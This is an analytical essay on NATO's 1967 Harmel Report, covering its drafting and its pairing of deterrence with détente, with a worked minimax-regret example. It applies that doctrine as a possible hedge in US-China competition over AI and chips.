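# The 1967 Harmel Report's deterrence-and-détente doctrine as a hedge for AI competition

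## What is the deterrence-and-détente doctrine, and what was it a hedge against?

The deterrence-and-détente doctrine is the policy toward the Soviet Union that NATO adopted in December 1967. The allies would keep enough military strength to discourage an attack while seeking better relations with the Soviet Union and its partners in Eastern Europe. The founding document is usually called the Harmel Report, after Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister who had proposed the study behind it a year earlier. One can read the policy as a hedge because it might have served the allies tolerably well whether Soviet leaders wanted to expand or mainly feared attack.

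### Two alliances and one policy

NATO grew out of the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. Under Article 5, the members agreed to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. They had reason to worry. In February 1948 the Communist Party of Czechoslovakia had overthrown an elected government with covert Soviet backing, and later that year Soviet forces had blockaded West Berlin. NATO's own short history lists deterring Soviet expansion first among the alliance's founding purposes, along with preventing a revival of militarism in Europe and encouraging European political integration.

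West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, and on 14 May the Soviet Union and seven Eastern European states signed the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet counterpart to NATO. The *Warsaw Pact Treaty* (1955), available in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, committed them to help any member that came under armed attack in Europe and to set up a joint military command. They justified the treaty by saying that a "remilitarized Western Germany" inside the Western bloc had increased the danger of another war.

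Both frightened governments and expansionist governments that wanted to look frightened would write such a preamble, so the text is weak evidence of which kind wrote it. Soviet conduct was not much easier to interpret. Soviet forces invaded Hungary in 1956 and led an invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, eight months after NATO adopted its new policy. Both invasions showed that Soviet leaders would use force to hold what they already controlled, but not whether they wanted more, and Western governments had to make policy without knowing.

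In NATO's *The Future Tasks of the Alliance* (1967), the ministers of the fifteen member states gave the alliance two functions. The first was to deter aggression and defend its members' territory. The second was to seek a more stable relationship with the East in which the two sides could solve their political disputes, above all the division of Germany. The ministers held that the first function made the second possible, because military security gave governments the confidence to negotiate. They saw relaxing tension as a step toward a European settlement, not the final goal. A policy that pursues strength and talks with the same rival at the same time is a two-track policy, made up of a strength track and a talks track.

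### Deterrence, détente and hedging

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. The expected loss depends on how much harm the defender could do and how likely the defender is to do it. For example, a government might value a piece of territory at 10 and count a war over it as a loss of 100. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the defender will fight, its expected loss is 5, and the attack looks worthwhile. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is 20, and the attack no longer looks worthwhile.

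Both numbers are the attacker's beliefs. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can fail if the two sides hold different beliefs about the harm or its likelihood. A defender may fully intend to fight and still fail to deter an attacker who doubts it.

Détente is a deliberate easing of tension between rivals through contacts, negotiation and agreements. It does not require friendship, or even much trust. NATO describes the détente of the 1960s as the product of "a grudging acceptance of the status quo" in Europe. That description does not quite fit the policy of 1967, since the ministers wanted détente to help end the division of Germany, which was the most important part of the status quo.

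A hedge is a policy that a government chooses because it limits the loss if the government has misjudged its rival. It is similar to home insurance, which owners buy because a fire would be ruinous, even though in most years they get nothing back. The disadvantage of a hedge is that a government that knew for certain what its rival wanted could usually do better with a policy designed for those aims alone.

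The clearest argument for hedging of this sort comes from Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*. Where governments cannot remove their uncertainty about a rival's intentions, he wrote, they should design policies that "will not fail disastrously even if they are based on incorrect assumptions". In practice this meant joining threats and a visible willingness to fight with reassurances and a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests. Jervis did not pretend that this was easy. He added that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully come to grips with the task, and he was writing two decades after NATO had announced that it would attempt something of the kind. (Decision theorists have a more exact version of the idea, the rule of minimax regret, which selects the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest.)

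### Two ways to misjudge a rival

A government can misjudge whether its rival is expansionist or security-seeking, and the policy that suits one can be disastrous with the other. An expansionist state will take what it can get and reads concessions as weakness, while a security-seeking state arms mainly because it fears attack or domination.

*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), lecture notes from an MIT OpenCourseWare course on American foreign policy, describes how concessions can lead to war. A government mistakes an expansionist rival for a frightened one and offers concessions to calm it. The rival's leaders conclude that their threats produced the concessions, so they make new threats and demands. When the government finally refuses to concede more, they do not believe it and push on, which starts the war the concessions were supposed to prevent.

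British and French policy toward Hitler in the 1930s is the standard illustration, though it fits imperfectly. Jervis argues that war was inevitable because both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace would have required. Had the British and French understood Hitler, he argues, they would have fought much earlier, while the balance of forces still favoured them, and won a quick and fairly easy victory.

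Now suppose the rival is frightened and the government mistakes it for an expansionist. The government arms and issues warnings. The rival's leaders see their fears confirmed and arm in reply, which the government takes as proof of the hostility it suspected. This cycle, in which each side's defensive measures frighten the other into more of the same, is called a spiral. It can lead two states with only minor differences to war, even if neither misreads the other. *Three Types of Spirals* (Van Evera, 2018) distinguishes spirals that arise from the security dilemma, in which a state knows that its own safety measures also endanger others but takes them anyway.

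The Korean War shows how a government can miss its own part in the process. In 1950, as American troops moved toward the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of Chinese intervention because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed it had no reason for alarm, and they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

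The same blind spot undermines a common argument for relying on strength alone. Jervis reports a version from Richard Perle, later a US assistant secretary of defense, who was describing Senator Henry Jackson's views. On this view, Americans who were unsure of Soviet intentions should build up their arms, because the buildup would be necessary if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only waste money if it was peaceful. This covers only one of the two mistakes, because it ignores the possibility that the buildup itself could turn a frightened rival into a dangerous one.

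Jervis thought that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. People think well of their own motives and assume that others can see them, and they notice an invasion or a new missile more readily than a quiet withdrawal. He also warned against the opposite error of seeing a spiral wherever tension is rising. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s because their aims in China were incompatible, and their threats mostly revealed that conflict rather than created it. So a state cannot tell from the pattern of events which kind of rival it faces. Jervis wrote that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with all the records open.

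Real states also don't fit the two types well. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, some aggressors do not know that they are aggressors, and Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II is the model case. Concessions may be safer with such a state, because its leaders will not conclude that the other side has recognized their plans and is too afraid to resist. Jervis doubted that Britain could have relaxed in 1914 even if Germany had no wish to dominate Europe, because a country with Germany's power, restlessness and paranoia was a menace anyway. The two types are best understood as the ends of a range, and a policy that works for both ends has some chance of working for the middle.

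### War that neither side intends

Whatever kind of rival a government faces, war can also begin by accident or miscalculation, even when both states would have preferred peace.

The risk of war is greatest when striking first brings a large advantage. *Military Power and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 2018) explains that leaders in this position may attack solely because they expect an attack and cannot risk being hit first. Its examples include Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which came six months before NATO adopted its policy. Nuclear war would be so terrible that no sane leader should choose it, but this helps only while leaders remain in control. Jervis noted that leaders may find it hard to keep control in a crisis if they have given local commanders the authority to fire nuclear weapons. Leaders can also commit themselves to a threat because they wrongly believe the other side will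 back down, and then find that they cannot retreat. The United States and the Soviet Union had come close to war over Cuba in 1962, five years before the Harmel Report.

Judging Soviet aims correctly would not have removed this danger. The danger gave the allies a reason to talk to Soviet leaders even if those leaders were as expansionist as the most pessimistic Western officials believed.

### Why the question returns with AI

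The most capable AI systems require large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can design or make. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), names the United States and China as the two frontrunners in AI and lists computing capacity first among the areas where the United States should widen its lead. US export rules (chip controls) already restrict China's access to these chips.

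The scarcity of chips makes the old problem harder. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes warn that concessions are especially risky when the resource is cumulative, meaning that each gain helps the rival take more. Computing power plausibly qualifies, since a country can use it to build better AI for economic and military ends. That is a reason to withhold chips if China is expansionist, but if China is seeking security, withholding them confirms its fear that the United States means to hold it back.

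American observers disagree about what kind of rival China is. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees issued a joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), on Chinese open-weight models, which are AI models that anyone may download and run. The chairmen treated these models as an instrument of foreign influence. They called their release "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence" and compared it with the spread of cheap Chinese telecoms equipment through American networks. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a more domestic project, in which China is making fairly narrow investments in manufacturing and consumer products, hoping to spread productivity gains through its economy without inflating a bubble. CSIS lists open-source platforms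 as one part of this plan for growth. Either kind of rival would want growth, so the CSIS account makes China look less menacing without showing that it is harmless.

A similar dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* presents the Chinese party-state as convinced that AGI is both attainable and necessary. Part of its evidence is a statement by the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, but an executive's enthusiasm is a weak guide to a government's intentions. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* sets out the disagreement as a dialogue. A believer points to AGI initiatives in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, and a skeptic replies that their fine print is mostly about healthcare, government services and urban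 management. China's declared ambition does not settle the dispute either. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) recalls that a 2017 government plan set the goal of becoming the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, which could express a wish to dominate or a wish not to depend on others.

Chinese officials describe American policy as an effort to hold China back. After the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). On the same day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*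 (2026). Ministries choose such words for effect, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how closely they match its private view. But American sources give the charge plenty of support. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported that both parties in Congress support keeping the American lead, and CNAS urges the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority" over China. A Chinese official has reason to regard that as a bid for dominance, even though an American official may regard it as prudent defence.

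Miscalculation is a danger here too. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps places the main risk in the period before AGI arrives, when governments will be deeply unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. Karl Mueller adds that leaders who think a rival is about to gain the means of disarming them may start a war to prevent it, even if the feared weapon would never have worked. James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AGI will overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. Even if he is right, Mueller's worry remains, because frightened leaders could still believe otherwise and attack.

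US policy toward China has also had two tracks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Biden administration combined competition in technology and military posture with restraint, and used talks to reduce misperception and manage risk. The comparison to NATO's 1967 policy comes from an analyst and is not official doctrine. No known US government document on AI policy names the Harmel Report as its model.

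## What does the Harmel Report say, and did its authors mean it as insurance?

The Harmel Report came out of a crisis inside NATO. On 7 March 1966 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, told President Lyndon Johnson that France was withdrawing its forces from NATO's integrated command, which put allied forces under common commanders. Foreign troops in France would have to leave or accept French command, and NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels.

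France stayed in the alliance itself, but nobody knew for how long. Bagnato's *NATO in the mid-1960s* follows the crisis through the diaries of Manlio Brosio, the Italian diplomat who was then NATO's secretary-general. In 1964 de Gaulle told Brosio that the United States would not come to Europe's aid against a Soviet attack, and Brosio came away with the impression that France would leave the treaty in 1969.

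That year mattered because Article 13 let any member leave with a year's notice once the treaty had been in force for twenty years. According to NATO's history page *Harmel Report*, some people feared that the alliance would no longer exist three years later. They had no good reason to fear this, because a country that left would end only its own membership.

Governments also had to persuade voters. Soviet leaders had stepped back from war over Cuba and Berlin, and the historian Lawrence Kaplan writes that the European allies in particular had come to assume that East–West relations were becoming normal, if often adversarial. The Vietnam War added to the strain, as most of the allies strongly opposed it by 1967, largely because they sensed that it was drawing American troops and resources away from Europe. According to the CIA's *The Harmel Study* (1967), a secret memorandum dated a week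 before ministers approved the report, no allied government doubted it still needed NATO as a military deterrent, but many thought the public, especially young people, did not sufficiently understand why.

### A year of drafting

Pierre Harmel proposed his study in November 1966, and the allied foreign ministers agreed to it the next month. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, consented on condition that the study would not lead to political integration within NATO. The CIA analysts noted that he later regretted consenting.

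Brosio, who had to chair the work, thought the proposal "crackbrained". He reasoned that opening a study by asking whether the alliance was necessary would make doubts about it look legitimate. When the Belgian representative said a crucial question was what mission to find for NATO, Brosio wrote in his diary, "As if it needed to be found."

In February 1967 the allies set up a Special Group under Brosio, which divided the work among four subgroups. Each subgroup's rapporteur wrote on his own responsibility and committed no government, so some of the reports were very personal.

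The first subgroup dealt with East–West relations. The Scandinavian governments objected to a West German rapporteur, so Klaus Schütz of West Germany shared the post with Adam Watson of Britain. Norway, Denmark, Britain and Canada wanted NATO to develop moves toward a settlement with the Soviet Union. The West Germans, with strong French support, preferred to handle their own relations with the East.

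Paul-Henri Spaak, a Belgian and former NATO secretary-general, ran the second subgroup, on relations among the allies. He wanted the allies to follow common policies on current issues, and he warned that communism had not given up its ambitions. The French representative objected vehemently, with Danish and Canadian backing, but Spaak refused to change his text.

The third subgroup, on defence, caused the least trouble, probably because the other fourteen allies had already settled their military differences after France withdrew. Its rapporteur, the senior US State Department official Foy Kohler, proposed that the allies explore balanced force reductions with the East and create a permanent committee on arms control. The Norwegians and Danes joined the French in complaining mildly that he understated the prospects for détente.

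C.L. Patijn, a Dutch professor of international relations, led the fourth subgroup, on problems outside the treaty area. He wanted common policies there too, but France and at least five other governments objected.

The rapporteurs met at Ditchley Park, in England, on 11 and 12 October. An American and a Belgian official condensed the four reports into a sixteen-page summary, apparently to remove the most contentious phrases. Patijn disliked the result and rewrote two sections. The rapporteurs then agreed to attach a letter explaining that the summary was no substitute for the reports.

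None of this satisfied the French. On 25 October their representative, Seydoux, called the summary "absolutely unacceptable even as a point of departure for discussion". Brosio responded by writing a short paper that referred to no earlier document. In early November the West Germans believed they had agreed with the French on how to end the study, but Seydoux cancelled the agreement on the morning of the Special Group's meeting, the day after de Gaulle and Couve de Murville talked. A day later he agreed to "stand aside" while Brosio drafted what Seydoux called a "superfluous seventh document".

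Belgium and France found a way out through an informal understanding on the weekend of 18–20 November, under which the alliance would strengthen its cohesion but not control national policy. On 22 November the Special Group worked for twelve hours on a report for the ministers. Where its members could not agree, they wrote alternative phrases for the ministers to choose between. Nearly all of these disputes were between France and the other fourteen allies. They concerned Soviet military strength, whether contacts with the East should be bilateral or multilateral, and how far the allies should harmonize their policies.

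By then the French had worn out much of their allies' patience. The other fourteen allies hinted that they might move the follow-up work to the Defence Planning Committee, in which France did not take part. In Kaplan's account, France reluctantly accepted a reduced version of the recommendations to avoid further isolation. The ministers approved the report on 14 December.

France won changes between the November draft and the published text. The fourteen had wanted to write that the way to peace was "not to dissolve existing groupings", a plain rebuke to de Gaulle. The ministers dropped those words and kept only the harmless half of the sentence, about using the alliance constructively for détente. They also cut the word "central" from the draft's description of NATO as a "central clearing house" for views.

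British officials had a large part in the report, but so many people contributed that no one country can claim it. Macintyre's *Britain, Germany and the Harmel report* describes close cooperation between Britain and West Germany as co-rapporteurs. NATO's list of archive files, *Future Tasks of the Alliance*, includes a July 1967 draft by Watson suggesting basic ideas for all the rapporteurs' papers. But it also includes a memorandum from Kohler dated one day later and a Belgian outline of the general report from the end of that month.

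### The seventeen paragraphs

In the report's first three paragraphs, the ministers recall how the study began, thank the rapporteurs and conclude that the alliance can handle its future tasks with the methods it already has. That conclusion suited France, which opposed any new NATO machinery. In paragraph 4 they describe how the world has changed since 1949. Western Europe has recovered, the communist world is "no longer monolithic", and the Soviet doctrine of peaceful coexistence has changed the form of the confrontation "but not the basic problems".

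Paragraph 5 of the text published by NATO sets out the policy of two functions. The allies meant to deter "other forms of pressure" as well as aggression, so they had in mind Soviet intimidation as well as invasion. They promised enough military capability to assure "the balance of forces", a more modest aim than superiority. They also held that "instability and uncertainty" in Europe still ruled out a balanced reduction of forces.

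The report's best-known sentence is "Military security and a policy of détente are not contradictory but complementary." The ministers called collective defence the "necessary condition" for effective policies of relaxing tension, and they expected détente to fail if the allies' forces decayed. But they did not make defence conditional on progress in the talks, so the allies would keep their forces even if negotiations failed.

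Historians differ over how much weight the report gives to defence and to détente. Kaplan sees it as a call by smaller nations for NATO to give the two equal status as its major functions. Rynning (2017) argues in *The divide* that the ministers connected the two and ranked defence first. The wording of paragraph 5 favours Rynning's reading. They disagree less than this suggests, because Kaplan also holds that military strength made détente possible, and he adds that American policymakers did not believe détente could have equal status.

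The Harmel Report says in paragraph 7 that the allies, as sovereign states, are "not obliged to subordinate their policies to collective decision". Each should do its part to improve relations with the East, but "the pursuit of détente must not be allowed to split the Alliance", and they are most likely to succeed if they stay on "parallel courses". The warning against a split addressed Brosio's worry that American and French dealings with Moscow would leave West Germany feeling abandoned and push it to seek a bargain of its own.

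Paragraphs 8 and 9 state the purpose of the talks. The ministers found "ground for hope" that the Soviet and East European governments might eventually see the advantages of working toward a settlement. But they held that no final settlement was possible without a solution to the German question, and that any settlement must end the barriers between the two halves of Europe. The ultimate purpose was "a just and lasting peaceful order in Europe", with security guarantees. These large demands would not have reassured a Soviet leader who mainly feared a strong, reunited Germany.

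The Harmel Report's next three paragraphs cover procedure. Contacts with the East would remain mostly bilateral, although some subjects needed a multilateral solution. The United States, Britain and France would keep their special responsibilities for Germany, working with the West German government and consulting the other allies. Meanwhile, the alliance would prepare for the time when fruitful talks on these questions became possible.

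In paragraph 13 the ministers promised to intensify their studies of disarmament and arms control, "including the possibility of balanced force reductions". They gave no figures or dates, made no offer, and no longer mentioned Kohler's permanent committee. Soviet diplomats noticed the idea because the ministers also mentioned balanced reductions in the communiqué from the same meeting. Guderzo (2007), in *Johnson and the Atlantic Alliance in 1967*, recounts that on 18 December the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked whether this was an operational decision or only a "statement of intent". The State Department's Eugene Rostow replied that it was a general statement of policy and that specific proposals would follow.

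The remaining paragraphs mostly set out a work programme. The allies would examine the defence of exposed areas, especially the south-eastern flank, and those who wished could consult on crises outside the treaty area. Their permanent representatives in Brussels would carry the studies forward.

### How allies who disagreed could sign

The allies disagreed about the Soviet Union. In 1967, according to Guderzo, Britain, Canada and Denmark pushed for active approaches to the East, while the United States took an intermediate position and urged special caution on political and security matters. After the Six-Day War in June, the US representative to NATO, Harlan Cleveland, noticed that opinion across the whole range of allies had become more pessimistic about Soviet motives. De Gaulle differed more from the other allies, because he regarded the Soviet Union as a possible partner in a new European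 order and wanted both NATO and the Warsaw Pact to matter less.

They also disagreed, in Rynning's account, about whether détente was a means or an end. Governments that saw it as a means wanted to start with small agreements and let these change the relationship gradually. Those that saw it as an end thought détente was the condition of Europe after a settlement, so the settlement had to come first. West Germany had long held the second view. Under the Hallstein doctrine of 1955, it refused diplomatic relations with countries that recognized East Germany. Its position was softening by 1967, and that January it opened relations with Romania. But Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger still saw détente as the quality of a new order, while his foreign minister, Willy Brandt, was keener to explore contacts with the East.

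The report had something for each government. Those that favoured small steps could cite paragraph 9, which calls the relaxation of tension "part of a long-term process". Kiesinger could cite the statement in paragraph 8 that no final settlement was possible without Germany. The French could cite the sentence on sovereign states, and the Americans could cite paragraph 5, which made strength the condition for everything else. The ministers credited NATO with helping to stop communist expansion in Europe, which implied a view of past Soviet conduct. They did not judge what Soviet leaders wanted in 1967, so no government had to accept a view on that in order to sign.

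Rynning argues that France and West Germany signed because both had run out of good alternatives, so clever wording alone does not explain their agreement. France had done so much to promote détente that it could hardly oppose NATO's version of it. West Germany had to anchor détente in a solid alliance or risk drifting between East and West. Citing the historian Helga Haftendorn, Rynning adds that West Germany accepted the idea of a general East–West conference reluctantly and only at the very end.

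To reach agreement, the ministers kept the report vague. They did not say what the Soviet Union would have to do to earn a reduction in forces, or how the allies would know that détente was failing. Brosio, who had watched the whole process, later said of the report, "There is nothing spectacular in it, nothing unforeseen."

### Was it insurance?

The ministers never said in the report's seventeen paragraphs that they were combining strength with talks in case they had misjudged the Soviet Union. They came closest when they gave uncertainty as a reason for keeping forces and hope as a reason for talking. Evidence that they were hedging would have to come from what officials wrote elsewhere.

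The best evidence is the guidance NATO (1967) gave its military authorities through the Defence Planning Committee. The committee observed that Soviet leaders had become more cautious in Europe in recent years but had not renounced their ultimate aim of spreading communist influence throughout the world. It considered a deliberate attack unlikely as long as the West could inflict catastrophic damage on Soviet society even after a surprise nuclear strike. But it did not rule one out, because Soviet leaders might come to doubt the allies' unity, determination or ability to resist.

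The committee thought an attack was unlikely partly because NATO was armed, so its low estimate does not show that it believed Soviet leaders were harmless. In this respect NATO's arms differ from home insurance, which does not make a fire less likely.

The committee came closer to an insurer's reasoning when it discussed warning time. It thought a period of rising tension, perhaps of weeks or even months, would probably precede any aggression. Estimates of the warning ranged from 4 to 15 days if the Warsaw Pact gave up strategic surprise to build up an 80-division attack in central Europe. But the committee told planners to allow for an attack with little or no strategic warning, since relying on the likelier case would involve "considerable risk". It was asking the allies to pay for protection against a kind of attack it did not expect. It also listed accident and miscalculation as separate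 ways a war might start and then grow.

The same guidance called for a new strategy, which NATO adopted in December 1967 in a classified document known as MC 14/3. For the previous decade NATO had relied on massive retaliation, the threat of an all-out nuclear response. The crises over Berlin had shown the weakness of that threat, which is hard to believe when the provocation is small. Under the new strategy, called flexible response, NATO could choose among three answers to an attack:

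- direct defence, which meant trying to stop the attack where it occurred;
- deliberate escalation, which meant widening or intensifying the fighting so that the attacker faced a growing risk of nuclear war;
- a general nuclear response.

NATO's history page presents the Harmel Report as a way to convey the spirit of this secret strategy to the public. If so, the published text reflects some of the planners' caution. But there was a limit to what the allies would spend on defence. The committee expected the share of national income going to defence up to 1975 to be no higher than in 1965, and possibly lower.

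Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, made a similar case in April 1967 to Senator Mike Mansfield, who wanted to reduce American forces in Europe. Rusk wrote that one could hope Soviet leaders had given up trying to change the borders between the blocs by unilateral action, but he asked whether the United States could dismantle its defences on the basis of presumptions and hopes. Guderzo takes this to mean that the American presence was justified whether or not Moscow was acting in good faith.

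All of this protects against only one mistake, trusting Soviet leaders too much. The committee did not ask whether NATO's forces might frighten a Soviet leadership that had no plans to attack. The ministers called collective defence "a stabilising factor in world politics". They assumed that others could see their good intentions, an assumption that Jervis later identified as a cause of spirals.

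Only the talks track could have insured against frightening a defensive rival, but the record suggests that officials wanted it largely for other reasons. The CIA analysts wrote that by the autumn of 1966 everything pointed to reaffirming NATO's relevance "in order to resell it to European electorates". Deterrence no longer persuaded enough people, so many governments looked for a second rationale and found it in managing détente.

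American planning for the study supports the same reading. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1967), sent that September, officials asked for a brief public document "designed for maximum public impact", with a "careful balance between detente and deterrence" and at least one clearly defined proposal from each subgroup. They thought such proposals would have the greatest effect on opinion and make up for the "relatively undramatic" points about Western strength. Brosio saw the same pressure to show the public that NATO was alive. Privately, he thought détente would bring "no compensation from the enemy".

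The CIA memorandum weakens the idea that the allies added talks because they feared they had misread Moscow. But it is not a neutral record of motives. Its subject was bargaining among allies before a ministerial meeting, so its analysts naturally focused on politics, just as military planners naturally wrote about threats. A government could also want both to win over voters and to insure itself. Voters who see no purpose in an alliance will eventually stop paying for its forces, so a government that wants protection against a Soviet attack has to keep them willing to pay.

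The main historians of the episode also look first to the alliance's internal troubles. *Détente versus Alliance* (Bozo, 1998) calls the problem of the mid-1960s "a crisis of legitimacy" and argues that the report solved it by giving NATO a new rationale, managing European security as well as defending its members. *Crisis and Opportunity* (Wenger, 2004) concludes that the exercise restored NATO's political purpose after the French challenge and helped to bring the European states into détente, which had been a matter between the two superpowers. Haftendorn, too, places the report in a crisis of credibility and treats it as NATO's adaptation to a period of détente. These conclusions about what the report did for the alliance are compatible with the insurance reading but lend it little direct support.

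The ministers thus produced a policy that could work as a hedge, but they left no good evidence that they had designed all of it as one. Fifteen governments with different convictions about Moscow agreed on roughly the policy that a single government might have chosen if it had been unsure about Moscow. But a government that was deliberately hedging would have asked how much military strength was enough to deter Soviet leaders and how much would start to alarm them. The allies were negotiating a text they could all sign, and on that question they only promised, in paragraph 13, to study balanced force reductions.

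## Why might strength plus talks work against either kind of rival?

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described two routes to war: misplaced concessions in the deterrence model and mutual fear in the spiral model. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, governments in both models choose a policy because they mistakenly expect the rival to comply, and the policy leads to war instead. The choice between threats and concessions does not always matter, since sometimes both work and sometimes both fail.

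A government that does not know which model applies might combine threats with concessions. Each could undermine the other, but NATO's ministers called strength and détente complementary in 1967. If they were right, each makes the other more effective.

### Why strength can make talks safer

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from Rousseau's Stag Hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal, and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so the only reason to leave is the fear that someone else will.

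How much this fear matters depends on what a hunter loses if the others desert him. A hunter who will starve without a meal that day will probably take the rabbit, even if he trusts his companions, but a well-fed one can risk waiting for the stag. Likewise, a state that can survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack has what Jervis called a "margin of time and error". It can wait to see what its rival does and need not match every new weapon immediately.

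Americans argued about the size of this margin when they debated whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would remain safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

The Stag Hunt supports the ministers' view that military security gave governments the confidence to negotiate, but it does not support every kind of strength. If a state is safe because it is much more powerful than its neighbours, it can exploit them, and they will arm in response. Jervis thought it best if a state would lose little when a rival cheated but a lot if cooperation collapsed. The ministers had promised a balance of forces, which comes closer to that condition than superiority does.

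Talks can make a rival's strength less frightening. When Khrushchev indicated in 1962 that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also stressed to Kennedy that Soviet leaders knew they could not successfully attack the United States. He was telling the Americans that they had no reason to strike first.

Competition with an expansionist rival is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in a single round by cheating, whatever the other does. Cooperation can become rational if the game continues indefinitely, because a player who cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. So talks may still produce limited bargains with an expansionist, as long as the other side is strong enough to make cheating unprofitable.

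### A worked example

Suppose that in 1967 the allies could arm and refuse to negotiate, cut their forces and offer concessions, or follow the two-track policy. The table shows a score for each policy, with lower scores being better. The scores are invented, and the ranking of the policies depends on them.

| Policy | Cost if the rival is expansionist | Cost if the rival is security-seeking | Regret if expansionist | Regret if security-seeking | Largest regret |
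|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength alone | 2 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Conciliation alone | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Both together | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy against the rival the allies actually face. Against an expansionist, strength alone is best, with a loss of 2. Conciliation has a loss of 10, so its regret is 8. Against a security-seeking rival, conciliation is best, with a loss of 1, and strength alone has a regret of 7. The two-track policy is never the best choice, but its regret is only 1 against one rival and 2 against the other.

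The rule of minimax regret is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here the largest regrets are 7, 8 and 2, so the allies should choose the two-track policy. They can apply the rule without estimating how likely the Soviet Union is to be expansionist, which is useful when nobody can agree on that.

If they do have an estimate, they can compare expected costs instead. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is expansionist. Then:

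- strength alone has an expected cost of 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 6*p*;
- conciliation alone has an expected cost of 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*;
- the two-track policy costs 3 whatever *p* is.

The two-track policy beats conciliation when *p*, the probability that the rival is expansionist, is above 2/9 (about 22 per cent), and it beats strength alone when *p* is below 5/6 (about 83 per cent). A government should therefore conciliate if its estimate of *p* is below this range and rely on strength alone if it is above.

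The range between these figures is wide enough that governments could disagree about the chance and still prefer the two-track policy. One ally might put it at 30 per cent and another at 80 per cent. This could help explain how the fifteen allies signed the same report without agreeing on what Soviet leaders wanted.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two tracks help each other. If combining them merely averaged the costs of the two simpler policies, the combination would cost 6 against an expansionist and 4.5 against a security-seeking rival. Its largest regret would be 4, so it would still be the minimax-regret choice. But at every value of *p*, at least one of the simpler policies would have an expected cost as low or lower, so a government that trusted its estimate of *p* would have no reason to choose the combination.

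Senator Jackson's argument for arming when in doubt also depends on one of these numbers, the cost of strength alone against a peaceful rival. If a buildup in that case only wastes money, the cost might be 2.5 instead of 8, and strength alone would beat the two-track policy against both kinds of rival. The case for talks therefore depends on believing that spirals happen and do serious harm.

A table like this can also mislead by omission. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a British army memorandum comparing what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the Persian-Afghan border. He counted a British railway as a defensive advantage and a Russian one as an offensive advantage, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis pointed out that Nicholson had not mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

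### When strength damages the talks

In the example so far, the allies can arm without spoiling the talks. In practice, new weapons might convince a frightened rival that the talks are a trick. If this damage has a cost of *k*, the cost of the two-track policy against a security-seeking rival becomes 3 + *k*.

| Damage to the talks (*k*) | Largest regret of the two-track policy | Chance of an expansionist rival for which it has the lowest expected cost |
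|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 22 to 83 per cent |
| 2 | 4 | 36 to 75 per cent |
| 4 | 6 | 46 to 50 per cent |
| 5 | 7 | none |

At *k* = 5, the allies lose 8 against a security-seeking rival whether they follow the two-track policy or rely on strength alone. Against an expansionist, they still lose 3 with the two-track policy and 2 with strength alone, so adding talks would no longer help them against either rival.

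Once *k* passes about 4.1, one of the two simpler policies has a lower expected loss than the two-track policy, whatever the chance of an expansionist rival. Minimax regret still favours the two-track policy between 4.1 and 5, so a government that relied on that rule alone could keep the policy for too long.

The example suggests four conditions for the hedge to work:

- The strength must look defensive, or *k* will be large.
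- The talks must not weaken the strength, or the policy will cost much more than 3 against an expansionist.
- Each track must survive trouble in the other, or the government will end up with only one of them.
- The government must have time to learn about its rival and adjust.

### Strength that looks defensive

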